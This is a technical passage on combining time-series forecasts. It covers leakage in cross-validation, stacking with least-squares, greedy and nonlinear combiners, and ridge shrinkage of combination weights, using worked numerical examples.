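Many models learn from windows of consecutive values, such as ten days followed by the day to predict. If someone cuts these windows before splitting the data, some windows straddle the boundary and put test-period values into training examples, even when the data stay in time order. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect with a neural network on 1,462 days of temperatures. With unshuffled 10-fold cross-validation, the RMSE three days ahead was 2.30 when they cut the windows first and 2.89 when they split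 first, so cutting first understated the error by 20.5%. With a single chronological split, the difference was typically below 5%, since there is only one boundary. These results come from one short series and one model, so they may not carry over to other data.

### Other leaks

Scaling is another common source of leakage. If the mean and standard deviation used to scale a series come from its whole history, the training inputs reflect the level of the test period. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that making the folds afterwards can't remove information that a fitted transformation has already used. The same applies to smoothing a series or separating out its trend and seasonality. Each fold needs its own estimates for these steps, made from its training part alone. *Hybrid Neural-Classical Correction for Frozen Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) does this for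 stock returns between 9:30 and 10:30 in the morning. All its inputs come from before 9:30, and the volatility used for scaling comes only from training dates.

Revised data cause a less obvious leak. Statistical agencies revise GDP for months after its first release, so a simulation on today's database gives the forecasters figures that nobody had at the time. Each fold should use the versions that existed at its starting date. Similarly, simulating past demand forecasts with observed temperatures leaves out the error in the weather forecasts. The three French base forecasters differ only in their weather data, so with observed temperatures they would become identical and the combiner would have nothing to learn.

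Tuning forecasters on the windows used to train the combiner is harder to spot, because every individual forecast can still be out-of-sample. If a modeller tries 20 equally good settings of one model, and chance moves the measured error of each by a standard deviation of 10%, the best of the 20 will look about 19% better than it really is. A combiner trained on the same windows will give too much weight to whichever forecaster had the most tuning. Tuning on earlier windows and keeping the later ones for the combiner prevents this. Bosch and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving all their forecasters at default settings.

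Pretrained forecasters, which learn from many series before anyone applies them to a new one, can cause a leak that splitting can't fix, because their training data may already include the combiner's windows. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 such models and found that only 6% of 401 datasets had never been used to train any of them. Renamed and rescaled copies make overlaps hard to find. Leaks can also be indirect, since a model trained on the German stock index through the 2020 crash has learned something about the American index in the same months. A combiner trained on such windows would overrate the pretrained forecaster for the same reason that it overrated B. The safest windows start after the forecaster's training data ends. Bosch and colleagues included one pretrained forecaster,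 Chronos-Bolt, and took some of their datasets from the paper that introduced the Chronos family, so this problem may affect their results.

### The training table

The folds produce one table, with a row for each combination of series, date and step ahead, and a column for each forecaster. Here is an invented example with daily sales, a two-day horizon and three forecasters. The cutoff is the last date whose data the forecasters could use.

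| Series | Cutoff | Date | Step | A | B | C | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store 1 | 2 June | 3 June | 1 | 612 | 640 | 598 | 620 |
| Store 1 | 2 June | 4 June | 2 | 605 | 655 | 590 | 633 |
| Store 1 | 4 June | 5 June | 1 | 641 | 650 | 618 | 645 |
| Store 1 | 4 June | 6 June | 2 | 630 | 662 | 611 | 640 |
| Store 2 | 2 June | 3 June | 1 | 6.1 | 5.2 | missing | 5.8 |
| Store 2 | 2 June | 4 June | 2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | missing | 5.5 |

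The forecaster columns are the combiner's inputs and the last column is its target. The other columns identify the row, and a combiner may use them to group rows or as extra inputs. Forecasting software can produce this layout directly. In Nixtla's tutorial *Cross validation*, three 24-hour windows for one series give 72 rows, each with the series, date, cutoff, actual value and forecast. Those 72 rows carry less information than 72 independent errors would, because misjudging one day can push all 24 of its errors in the same direction.

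**Scaling across series.** A 3% miss is about 19 units at Store 1 and 0.17 at Store 2, so its squared error counts over 10,000 times as much at Store 1. Unless the large store matters that much more, the usual remedy is to divide each row's forecasts and actual value by a scale for its series, computed from data before the cutoff. One option is the denominator of MASE, the error measure that Bosch and colleagues minimised when they trained combiners for single-number forecasts.

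With a weighted average, scaling changes only how much each row counts in the fit. It matters more for nonlinear combiners, especially those built from decision trees, which can't output values much beyond the range of their training targets. For nonlinear combiners, Bosch and colleagues also tried standardising the base forecasts by their own mean and standard deviation, then reversing the scaling on the output. This uses no actual values, so it causes no leakage. Their best nonlinear combiner on average, a set of boosted decision trees, used this scaling.

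A combiner should be trained on forecasts made as far ahead as those it will combine, since the forecasters' rankings can change with the horizon. With hourly forecasts up to 48 hours ahead, fitting separate weights for each step leaves only one forty-eighth of the rows for each set. Pooling the steps gives steadier weights, but they may not suit any particular step. Bosch and colleagues tried both, and for single-number forecasts their best linear combiner used one weight per forecaster for all steps and series.

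Some forecasts will be missing, because forecasters crash, time out or reject series that are too short. If forecasters A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and C's forecast is missing, a simple fix is to rescale the other two weights to 0.625 and 0.375. In training, dropping every incomplete row can bias the sample, because forecasts are often missing for the hardest series. Comparing forecasters on different rows is worse, since a forecaster that produces nothing on difficult days would look accurate. Wildly wrong forecasts need a rule too. Several combiners in AutoGluon, an open-source machine-learning library, by default ignore any forecaster whose loss is more than ten times the median loss across forecasters, according to AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series*. Its combiner with separate weights for each series gives any series that wasn't in the training table the average weights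 of those that were.

### How many windows, and what to refit

Bosch and colleagues kept only series with at least 8 × H observations. They reserved one window of length H for the final test and five for training the combiners, which left the first fold as few as 2 × H observations to train on. For monthly data with an 18-month horizon, the shortest series allowed has 12 years of history, and its first fold trains on three.

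Bosch and colleagues then varied the number of validation windows from one to five, with 11 base forecasters and 50 datasets. With two windows, the linear combiner already did well, and multi-layer stacking, which trains several combiners and then another to merge their outputs, beat every other method. Nonlinear combiners gained most from additional windows. Picking the single best model worked best with one window, which they took as a sign that older windows are less informative about the test period.

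Two windows were probably enough because most of the datasets contain many series. The weekly traffic data, for example, have 862 series and an 8-week horizon, so two windows give 13,792 rows. A single weekly series with the same horizon would give only 16. Fitting ten free weights to 16 independent errors would raise the error variance by more than 60%, according to the estimation penalty from the previous section, so a plain average is safer with so little data.

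Multi-layer stacking also needs out-of-sample forecasts at each layer, because the first combiners can overfit, as base forecasters can. Bosch and colleagues trained the first combiners on all windows but the last, used them to forecast the last window, and trained the merging combiner on those forecasts. They then refitted the first combiners on all the windows. Refitting lowered the error in forecasting a range of outcomes, measured relative to the median of the base forecasts, from 0.950 to 0.945, and raised the median training time from 483 to 720 seconds. The gain is small, and they ran each method with only one random seed.

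Refitting the base forecasters on the full history gives them the most recent data, but the weights were learned for slightly different versions of them. Bosch and colleagues instead used the forecasters from the last fold for the test, which saves computation and is reasonable when one more window adds little to a long history. Refitting seems to help when the forecasters are used over a longer period. On 33 series of 3,000 values, Cerqueira and colleagues got the best average rank by retraining both the forecasters and the arbiters every 100 observations.

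## Stacking: learning the weights from past forecasts

Stacking treats combining forecasts as an ordinary prediction problem. It fits a second model to the training table from the previous section, with the base forecasts as inputs and the actual value as the target. Wolpert introduced the method in this general form in *Stacked Generalization* (1992), calling the base forecasters level-0 models and the second model the level-1 model.

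Wolpert left out one training example at a time, trained every level-0 model on the rest, and recorded each model's guess for the missing example. These guesses, paired with the right answers, became the training data for the level-1 model. He then retrained the level-0 models on all the examples. To predict a new case, he gave their guesses to the level-1 model and used its output. With time series, the level-0 models have to be trained only on data from before the examples they predict.

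Stacking includes two familiar ways of combining forecasts as special cases. If the level-1 model always copies the input with the lowest past error, stacking is the same as choosing the best single model by cross-validation. If the level-1 model ignores its training data and averages its inputs, stacking gives the plain average. Wolpert called both of these level-1 models "extraordinarily dumb" and expected better ones to improve on them.

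He tested this on English pronunciation, where the task was to predict the sound of the middle letter in a window of seven. Each of three level-0 models used only one letter, either the middle one or one of its two neighbours. On 2,189 test cases, the model with the middle letter was right 69% of the time and the other two 23% and 25%. The stacked model was right 88% of the time. The test favoured stacking because each level-0 model had information that the others lacked, whereas forecasters of the same series usually share most of their information.

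Wolpert also warned that a badly chosen level-1 model can do worse than the base models. In his example, a single base model is right 70% of the time, and whenever a particular guess is wrong, the right answer is the same alternative. Suppose the level-1 model looks up the last three times the base model made this guess and picks the answer that was right most often. There is a 22% chance that the base model was wrong at least twice, in which case the level-1 model switches to the alternative. Overall accuracy falls from 70% to 61%. With 21 past cases, the chance that the base model was wrong in most of them is under 3%. Wolpert therefore recommended level-1 models that are smooth and use large parts of the table at once.

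Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, compared four level-1 models on ten classification datasets. Each took as inputs the class probabilities from a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour method. Linear regression as the level-1 model beat choosing the best base model on nine datasets and tied on the tenth. A decision tree as the level-1 model did worse than choosing the best base model on seven datasets, naive Bayes on six and nearest neighbours on four.

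### Breiman's least-squares version

In 1996 Leo Breiman restricted the level-1 model to a weighted sum of the base predictions and fitted the weights by least squares to cross-validated predictions. Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2023), in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, describe how he chose the constraints on the weights. Unconstrained weights often overfitted, and the base predictions were highly correlated because they all estimated the same thing. Breiman first tried limiting the sum of the squared weights, as ridge regression does, but eventually settled on non-negative weights, which seemed to perform best.

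Breiman stacked only one kind of model at a time, according to NTNU's *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning*. In one experiment he grew a large decision tree and pruned it step by step to get 50 nested trees. In another he started with a large linear regression and dropped the least useful variable at each step to get 40 nested regressions. The fitted weights summed to 0.96 for the trees and between 0.7 and 0.9 for the regressions, according to Klusowski's talk on the same work, *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, although Breiman hadn't required any particular sum. Requiring the weights to sum to one seemed to make little difference to performance.

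The stacked tree had 33 splits, compared with 22 for the best single tree, so stacking could use detail that would have made a single tree overfit. Breiman reported that the stacked predictor "appears to almost always have lower prediction error" than the single model chosen by cross-validation, but he had no general proof. For forecasts, the plain average is often a harder benchmark than a single chosen model.

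### The regression behind the weights

Economists had already arrived at the linear version. In 1984 Clive Granger and Ramu Ramanathan showed that Bates and Granger's formula amounts to a regression with restrictions. The general problem is to choose an intercept a and weights w₁ to w_M that minimise

Σ (y − a − w₁f₁ − … − w_M f_M)²

where y is the actual value and the sum runs over the rows of the training table. For two forecasters, leaving out the intercept and setting w₂ = 1 − w₁ turns each row's error into (y − f₂) − w₁(f₁ − f₂). The least-squares solution is

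w₁ = Σ (y − f₂)(f₁ − f₂) / Σ (f₁ − f₂)²

If we write each forecast as the actual value plus its error, the numerator becomes Σ (e₂² − e₁e₂) and the denominator becomes Σ (e₁ − e₂)². This is Bates and Granger's formula with averages of the squares and products of past errors in place of the true variances and covariance.

Granger and Ramanathan compared this regression with two others, one that left the weights free and one that also added an intercept. They recommended the one with the intercept. It always has the lowest squared error on the rows used for fitting, because the other two are special cases of it. Its errors on those rows also average zero, even if the base forecasts are biased. Neither property is guaranteed on new data.

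The table below shows these regressions, and a fourth with both an intercept and weights that sum to one, fitted to the out-of-sample forecasts from A and B for the four days in the previous section. The last three columns show the same fits after adding 3 GW to every forecast from B. Four days are far too few for real use, but they show what each choice does.

| Regression | Weights on A, B | Intercept | Mean squared error | Weights, B raised | Intercept, B raised | Mean squared error, B raised |
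|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum to one, no intercept | 0.74, 0.26 | none | 2.67 | 0.87, 0.13 | none | 2.85 |
| Free, no intercept | 0.75, 0.25 | none | 2.67 | 0.73, 0.25 | none | 2.67 |
| Sum to one, intercept | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.06 | 2.67 | 0.75, 0.25 | −0.69 | 2.67 |
| Free, intercept | 0.89, 0.22 | −6.67 | 2.67 | 0.89, 0.22 | −7.33 | 2.67 |

### Whether to include an intercept

Leaving out the intercept assumes that the combination will be right on average without any correction. In the first row, raising B's forecasts by 3 GW halves B's weight, although a constant error is easy to subtract. With an intercept, the weights don't change.

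Estimating an intercept adds about V/n to the expected squared error, where V is the variance of the combined error and n is the number of independent rows. If V is 4 and there are 50 rows, it adds 0.08, so the intercept lowers the expected squared error only when the combination's bias is larger than about 0.3, the square root of 0.08. This calculation assumes that the bias persists. If the forecasts were 2 GW too high last year and are unbiased this year, the correction makes them 2 GW too low on average and adds 4 to the mean squared error.

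A single intercept also works poorly when series differ greatly in size. Adding 5 units barely changes the forecast for a store that sells 620 a day but nearly doubles it for one that sells 6, so a pooled regression needs scaled data or a separate intercept for each series.

### Whether the weights should sum to one

If the weights sum to one and there is no intercept, the combination is 80 GW whenever every base forecast is 80 GW. This protects the combination when the level of the series moves. The regression in the last row of the table fits the four days well, but its weights sum to 1.11 and its intercept is −6.67. It gives 82.2 GW if both forecasters predict 80, and 37.8 GW if both predict 40. Before B's forecasts are raised, the other three regressions stay within 0.1 GW of the value both forecasters predict. If the series has a trend, weights that don't sum to one can make the error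 grow steadily, even when the regression fits the past data well.

Requiring the weights to sum to one reduces accuracy when the base forecasters overreact. Suppose demand varies around a stable average with a variance of 4, and two forecasters each give the true value plus an independent error, also with a variance of 4. If the weights must sum to one, the best weights are 0.5 each and the mean squared error is 2. With free weights and an intercept, the best weights are one third each, which pulls the forecast a third of the way back to the long-run average and lowers the mean squared error to 1.33.

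Breiman's base models probably had this problem, because the larger ones fitted noise as well as signal. That would explain why his weights summed to less than one. Chen and colleagues found, both in theory and in experiments, that forcing the weights to sum to one can make stacking worse because it limits this shrinkage. Their results are for regressions on stable data, but for a series whose level drifts, it is usually safer to keep the sum at one and add a small intercept for bias.

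### Whether to allow negative weights

Requiring non-negative weights assumes that no forecaster is useful mainly because its forecast can be subtracted from another's. Breiman argued for the restriction because, if the weights also sum to one, the combination always lies between the lowest and highest base forecasts.

Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one limits the damage when forecasters that used to agree stop agreeing. Suppose two nearly identical forecasters each have error variance 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.99. The best weights are 0.5 each, but with 100 past errors the estimated weight on the first has a standard deviation of 0.7, so a fit of 1.2 and −0.2 would not be unusual. Those weights do little harm while the two forecasts stay close together. But if a data fault adds 10 GW to the first forecast, the combination rises by 12 GW. With the constraint,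 it would rise by at most 10 GW.

The restriction can reduce accuracy when some of the best weights are negative, as one was in the earlier example with error standard deviations of 2 and 3 and a correlation of 0.8. For two forecasters whose weights sum to one, the restricted fit cuts any weight above one back to one. According to a large-sample approximation, this lowers the expected variance in that example from 4.19 to 4.13 with only 10 past errors, because the unrestricted weight is so uncertain, but raises it from 3.89 to 4.01 with 50.

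Breiman and other researchers reported that stacked regressions reliably beat the best single model only with non-negative weights. Ting and Witten didn't find this in classification. They compared linear level-1 models with an intercept, without one, and with non-negative weights, and the error rates differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on nine of the ten datasets. On the tenth, the non-negative version did better by 0.6 points. They still recommended non-negative weights because they were easier to interpret. For one class in a dataset of digit displays, the weights without an intercept were −0.29, 0.21 and 0.81, and the non-negative ones were 0, 0.13 and 0.65.

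A penalty can limit extreme weights without forbidding negative ones. In *A Strong Baseline for Weekly Time Series Forecasting*, Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2020) stacked four forecasters with the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and can set some to zero. They chose the four for diversity as well as accuracy. One was a neural network trained on all the series together, two modelled yearly seasonality separately for each series, and one ignored seasonality, which is useful for series with less than a year of data.

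### Greedy ensemble selection

Least squares isn't the only way to find non-negative weights that sum to one. Rich Caruana and colleagues introduced greedy ensemble selection in 2004, and several automated forecasting systems use it by default. Bosch and colleagues give the algorithm:

1. Start with an empty ensemble.
2. For each forecaster, calculate the error on the training table of the plain average of the current ensemble plus that forecaster.
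3. Add the forecaster that gives the lowest error. The same one can be added repeatedly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, S.
5. Give each forecaster a weight equal to the number of times it was added, divided by S.

On the four days above, the first round adds A, whose mean squared error is 3.25 against 7.5 for B. The second adds B, because averaging A and B gives an error of 3.19, while a second copy of A would leave it at 3.25. The third and fourth rounds add A again and lower the error to 2.72 and then 2.67. The weights are now 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, almost the same as the least-squares weights. A fifth round must add one of the models, and even the better choice, A, raises the error to 2.70, so it is sensible to keep the ensemble from the best round.

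The method works with any error measure, including those that are hard to minimise with calculus, such as MASE. It also tends to give many forecasters zero weight, so a user can stop running them. With ten rounds, at most ten forecasters can have nonzero weight. Using few rounds (a small S) limits how finely the weights can fit the training table, which reduces overfitting. Bosch and colleagues tried 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds, and 100 had the best average rank. The method's main limitation is that it can't correct a bias that all the base forecasters share, because its output stays within their range.

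### Sharing weights across series, steps and quantiles

The weights can vary by series and, for probabilistic forecasts, by quantile, as well as by step ahead as in the previous section. A 0.9 quantile forecast is a value that the outcome should fall below 90% of the time. Separate weights for each quantile help when a forecaster predicts the middle of the range well but the extremes poorly.

Suppose 11 forecasters predict nine quantiles for 100 series, 48 steps ahead, and the training table has five windows. That makes 24,000 outcomes.

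| Weights vary by | Number of weights | Outcomes for each set of 11 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 24,000 |
| Quantile | 99 | 24,000 |
| Step | 528 | 500 |
| Series | 1,100 | 240 |
| Series and step | 52,800 | 5 |
| Series, step and quantile | 475,200 | 5 |

Separate weights for each quantile add little risk of overfitting, because every outcome helps to fit all nine sets. With separate weights for every series and step, there are only five outcomes to fit each set of 11 weights, so the weights can fit the training table almost perfectly and mean very little.

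Bosch and colleagues tested 18 linear combiners with different kinds of sharing. Some of them also let each output quantile draw on all nine quantiles from every forecaster. To keep the weights positive and make them sum to one, many of these combiners used the softmax function,

wᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

where the v can be any numbers, so an ordinary optimiser can search over them freely. The best linear combiner for quantile forecasts used one weight per forecaster and quantile, shared across all series and steps.

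Weights can also be partly shared. *Theoretical Guarantees of Learning Ensembling Strategies with Applications to Time Series Forecasting* (Hasson, Maddix and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty with four adjustable strengths. Three control how much the weights can differ between series, steps and quantiles respectively, and the fourth limits the size of the weights. When all four are zero, every weight is independent. As one of the first three grows, the weights become uniform along that dimension.

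For each candidate setting of the penalty strengths, they fit the weights on a first window of data and measure the error on a second. They then refit the weights on the second window with the best setting and forecast a third, retraining the base forecasters each time. Choosing the strengths on the same window used to fit the weights wouldn't work, because the error there is always lowest with no penalty.

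To check that the weights adapt, Hasson and colleagues added noise to the base forecasts that grew with the forecast horizon, by a different amount for each forecaster. On electricity data, the plain average's error rose from 0.062 to 0.567, while their method's error rose only from 0.049 to 0.059. The noise followed the same pattern in all the windows, so this test was easier than one in which the pattern changes.

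### Nonlinear combiners

A weighted average uses the same weights for every row. A nonlinear combiner can learn, for example, that forecaster A is reliable when it agrees with B but that C is better when A and B disagree. Boosted decision trees are a common choice. A decision tree splits the rows by questions such as "is A's forecast above 70 GW?" and predicts one value for each group. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones.

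Bosch and colleagues used the base forecasters' quantile forecasts as inputs, with one row for each series and time step. They trained a separate set of boosted trees for each quantile and also tried a neural network that predicted all the quantiles together. Separate models can predict quantiles that are out of order, such as a 0.9 quantile below the 0.8 quantile, so their outputs may need sorting.

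This flexibility has a drawback, as Wolpert's example of the level-1 model that looks up three past cases shows. Boosted trees also have no built-in assumption that each input is already a forecast of the target. An equally weighted average is a reasonable forecast before any fitting, but trees have to learn from the data that the output should rise with the inputs. This is one reason nonlinear combiners need more rows, and why they gained most from extra validation windows in the experiments by Bosch and colleagues.

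### Stacking the combiners

Since no combiner was best on all their datasets, Bosch and colleagues combined the combiners. Wolpert had already pointed out that a stacked model is itself a model, so it can go into another stack. Bosch and colleagues fixed a list of 14 combiners before running any experiments: the median, a greedy ensemble, nine linear combiners and three nonlinear ones. They merged these using greedy ensemble selection with 100 rounds, which gives each of the 14 one weight. As described in the previous section, they held back the last window for this merging step and then refitted the 14 combiners.

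When the combiners are weighted averages, the final result is also a weighted average. Suppose the plain average gives A and B weights of 0.5 each, and a fitted regression gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If greedy selection puts 0.25 on the plain average and 0.75 on the regression, A's final weight is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.8. This is part of the way back from the fitted weights to equal weights, and the size of the move depends on how well the fitted weights did on data not used to fit them.

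All 14 combiners received some weight on average. Greedy selection often chose boosted trees without scaling because they did very well on a few datasets, even though they did poorly on average by themselves. A weakness is that the final weights depend on a single window. Multi-layer stacking tended to underperform on the 11 of 50 datasets where the combiners varied widely in accuracy. Bosch and colleagues suspect that more data for the final step would help.

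### Why stacking can beat the best single model

Chen and colleagues proved a version of what Breiman had observed. Their base models are nested least-squares regressions, each containing all the terms of the one before it plus some more. They compare stacking with selecting one model by a criterion such as AIC, which adds a term to the training error for each coefficient. The stacked model has strictly lower expected squared error than the selected model if each base model has at least three more coefficients than the last and the penalty strength is suitable. The requirement of three resembles a result by Charles Stein and Willard James, who showed that shrinking a set of three or more estimates lowers their total expected error.

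The proof treats a large model as a sum of steps, each the difference between one model's predictions and those of the next smaller one. Selection keeps every step up to the chosen model at full size and drops the rest. Stacking keeps the same steps but shrinks each one, with later steps shrunk at least as much as earlier ones.

For example, suppose the first model has three coefficients and reduces the sum of squared residuals by 30σ², where σ² is the noise variance. The second adds three more coefficients and reduces the sum by another 15σ². AIC selects the second model. Chen and colleagues shrink each step by a fraction equal to a tuning value τ times the ratio of added coefficients to the reduction in the sum (in units of σ²). This rule applies when the ratios increase from step to step, as they do here, from 3/30 = 0.1 to 3/15 = 0.2. With τ = 0.5, the steps keep 95% and 90% of their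 size, which is the same as giving the small model a weight of 0.05 and the large one 0.90. The weights sum to 0.95, close to the 0.96 in Breiman's experiment with trees.

The gain tends to be larger when there is little data or the signal is weak, because selection is least reliable then. The theory also covers part of the result with 33 splits. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a slightly different penalty, the stacked model is always at least as large as the one AIC selects.

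The assumptions are restrictive. The noise must be independent and normal with a known variance, and the error is measured at the same input values as the training data. The terms in each model must not depend on the outcomes, so trees like Breiman's qualify only if their splits come from different data. The weights come from training error plus a penalty rather than from cross-validation.

Forecasting breaks most of these conditions. Models that use past values of the series don't have fixed inputs, errors often persist over time, and forecasts are for new dates. The models in a typical pool, such as exponential smoothing, a neural network and a model that repeats last season's values, aren't nested either. Shrinkage probably still helps such a pool, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem also doesn't compare stacking with the plain average.

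### Choosing among stacked combiners

Hasson and colleagues' theoretical result is about the choice between combiners, for example between several settings of their four penalties. Suppose someone trains a family of combiners and picks the one with the lowest error on separate validation data. For any positive number δ, the result for a finite family has the form

expected loss of the chosen combiner ≤ (1 + 2δ) × expected loss of the best one + error term

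The error term is proportional to ln(1 + number of candidates), so going from ten candidates to a thousand roughly triples it. It can also be made to shrink as the validation data grow. Earlier theory by Mark van der Laan and colleagues approximated combiners fitted to data with a long list of fixed ones, and its error term grew with the length of that list. The newer result avoids this and also covers families with continuously adjustable settings.

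If the plain average is one of the candidates, the bound limits how much worse the chosen combiner can be than that average. The limit is loose because, with δ = 0.05, it allows the chosen combiner to be 10% worse than the best candidate, plus the error term, and a smaller δ usually makes the error term larger. In the French demand example, all the combiners were within 2% of one another in RMSE.

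The result requires independent rows drawn from a single distribution, a loss that rarely takes extreme values and, for continuous settings, a loss that changes smoothly with them. Rows from the same 48-hour window are not independent, and conditions in the validation window may differ from those in the forecast period. Hasson and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't apply directly to time series and use it only to motivate their method.

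## Ridge combiners: keeping the learned weights stable

One of the four penalties in Hasson and colleagues' combiner limits the size of the weights. Linear stacking with only that penalty is ridge regression. The penalty helps most when the base forecasts are nearly the same, because least squares weights are least stable then.

Here is a small example, with two forecasters, four dates and no intercept.

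| Date | A | B | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Least squares gives A a weight of 1.77 and B a weight of −0.75, although both forecasters were within 0.4 of the outcome every time. These weights depend heavily on date 3, when B's forecast was above A's and the outcome was below both. If that outcome had been 3.1 instead of 2.8, the weights would have been 0.98 for A and 0.07 for B.

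The cause is collinearity, meaning that A and B move so closely together that the data contain little information about how to divide the weight between them. If A next predicts 5 and B predicts 6, the fitted combination is 4.37, below both forecasts.

### The ridge formula

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (y − w₁f₁ − … − w_M f_M)² + λ Σ wᵢ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To solve this, put the past forecasts in a matrix F, with one row per date and one column per forecaster, and the outcomes in a column y. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

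w = (F′F + λI)⁻¹ F′y

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At λ = 0 this is least squares.

In the example, F′F has 30 and 30.27 on its diagonal and 30.1 off it, and F′y is (30.6, 30.65). Least squares divides by the determinant, 30 × 30.27 − 30.1² = 2.09. This is a small difference between two numbers above 900, so a slight change in the data can change the weights a lot. A penalty of 1 raises the determinant to 31 × 31.27 − 30.1² = 63.36, and the weights become 0.54 and 0.46. Changing the third outcome to 3.1 now moves them only to 0.53 and 0.50.

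The formula also works when there are more forecasters than dates. Least squares then has no unique solution, but F′F + λI is invertible for any positive λ.

### Why ridge mostly shrinks the differences between similar forecasters

The eigenvectors of F′F are directions in which the weights can move. In the example, one direction raises both weights by almost the same amount, and the other raises A's weight and lowers B's. Each direction's eigenvalue d is the sum of squared changes in the combined past forecasts when the weights move one unit in that direction. It is 60.24 for the first direction and only 0.035 for the second, because moving weight from B to A hardly changes the combined forecasts.

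Least squares is accurate in the first direction and very inaccurate in the second. If the combination's errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the least-squares estimate in each direction has standard deviation σ/√d. With σ = 0.2, that is 0.03 for the first direction and 1.07 for the second.

Ridge multiplies the least-squares estimate in each direction by

d / (d + λ)

With λ = 1, ridge keeps 98% of the estimate in the first direction and 3% in the second. The overall level of the weights barely changes, while the split between A and B moves most of the way to even. The sum of these fractions, 1.02 here, measures how many weights the regression is effectively fitting. The estimation penalty described earlier grows with the number of fitted weights, so ridge reduces it.

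The cost is bias, because ridge also shrinks differences that are real. Suppose the best weights are a distance θ from the target in some direction. The expected squared error of the ridge estimate in that direction is

(σ²d + λ²θ²) / (d + λ)²

which is smallest at λ = σ²/θ². Noisy data call for a larger penalty, and a target far from the best weights calls for a smaller one. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* explains the success of equal weights in the same terms: they have no estimation error, but they ignore everything the training data show about the forecasters.

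### Shrinking towards zero or towards equal weights

The basic ridge penalty pulls every weight towards zero. With a strong penalty, this pulls the whole forecast down. Diebold and Pauly (1990), in *The use of prior information in forecast combination*, proposed shrinking towards equal weights instead, so that least squares and the plain average are the two extremes. The ridge version of this replaces λ Σ wᵢ² with λ Σ (wᵢ − 1/M)², and the solution becomes

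w = (F′F + λI)⁻¹ (F′y + (λ/M)**1**)

The only change is that λ/M is added to each entry of F′y. The table shows both versions on the four dates.

| Penalty λ | Weights on A, B, shrunk to zero | Forecast if A and B both predict 4 | Weights on A, B, shrunk to equal | Forecast if A and B both predict 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77, −0.75 | 4.09 | 1.77, −0.75 | 4.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.83, 0.19 | 4.07 | 0.83, 0.19 | 4.07 |
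| 1 | 0.54, 0.46 | 4.00 | 0.55, 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 10 | 0.44, 0.43 | 3.49 | 0.51, 0.50 | 4.06 |
| 100 | 0.19, 0.19 | 1.53 | 0.50, 0.50 | 4.03 |

At small penalties, shrinking the weights toward zero or toward equal weights hardly changes the result, because the data determine the overall level of the weights and both methods spread the weight more evenly across the forecasts. At a penalty of 100, shrinking toward zero gives a useless forecast, and shrinking toward equal weights gives almost exactly the plain average.

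With an unpenalised intercept, shrinking the weights towards zero pulls the forecast towards the average past outcome instead of towards zero. In the example, λ = 1 gives weights of 0.49 and 0.39 and an intercept of 0.36. This shrinkage can help when a series varies around a stable average, but if the series has moved to a new level, it pulls the forecast back towards the old one.

If the weights must sum to one, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so the basic penalty already shrinks them towards the plain average. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) uses this approach to combine 90 methods for forecasting large losses on the FTSE 100 share index. The penalised weights varied much less between methods than the unpenalised ones.

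Shrinking weights toward zero can be sensible when it applies to only some of them. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) deals with series that add up, such as sales by store and by region. A store's sales have a direct forecast and indirect ones, such as the regional forecast minus the other stores' forecasts. Shrinking the indirect weights to zero leaves the direct forecast, while shrinking all the weights to equality gives the average of all the candidate forecasts.

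### The Bayesian reading

Ridge also has an interpretation in terms of prior beliefs. Suppose the combination's errors are normal with variance σ², and before seeing any data the modeller believes that each weight is normally distributed around its target with variance τ². The most probable weights given the data are the ridge weights with

λ = σ²/τ²

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the modeller expects each weight to be within about 0.2 of its target, λ is 1. If the modeller instead expects each weight to be within about 0.05 of its target, λ is 16.

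Ridge stacking usually centres the prior for the weights on zero, as Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) point out in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*. This amounts to assuming that no forecaster has any value. A prior centred on equal weights is easier to defend, given how well the plain average performs.

Diebold and Pauly's own prior differs from ridge in one respect. According to Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, it was Arnold Zellner's g-prior. This prior is loosest in the directions where the data are least informative, so it shrinks every direction by the same proportion. The weights become

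w = equal weights + δ × (least-squares weights − equal weights)

with δ between 0 and 1. In the example, going halfway (δ = 0.5) gives 1.13 and −0.12. B's weight stays negative until δ falls below 0.40. Ridge corrects the unstable split with a penalty small enough to leave the well-estimated direction almost unchanged.

### Lasso and its equal-weight variants

The lasso's penalty is λ Σ |wᵢ|. Its pull toward zero doesn't weaken as a weight gets smaller, so it can make weights exactly zero. Ridge rarely does, because it shrinks weights in proportion to their size. When two forecasters are nearly identical, ridge tends to split the weight between them, while the lasso tends to keep only one.

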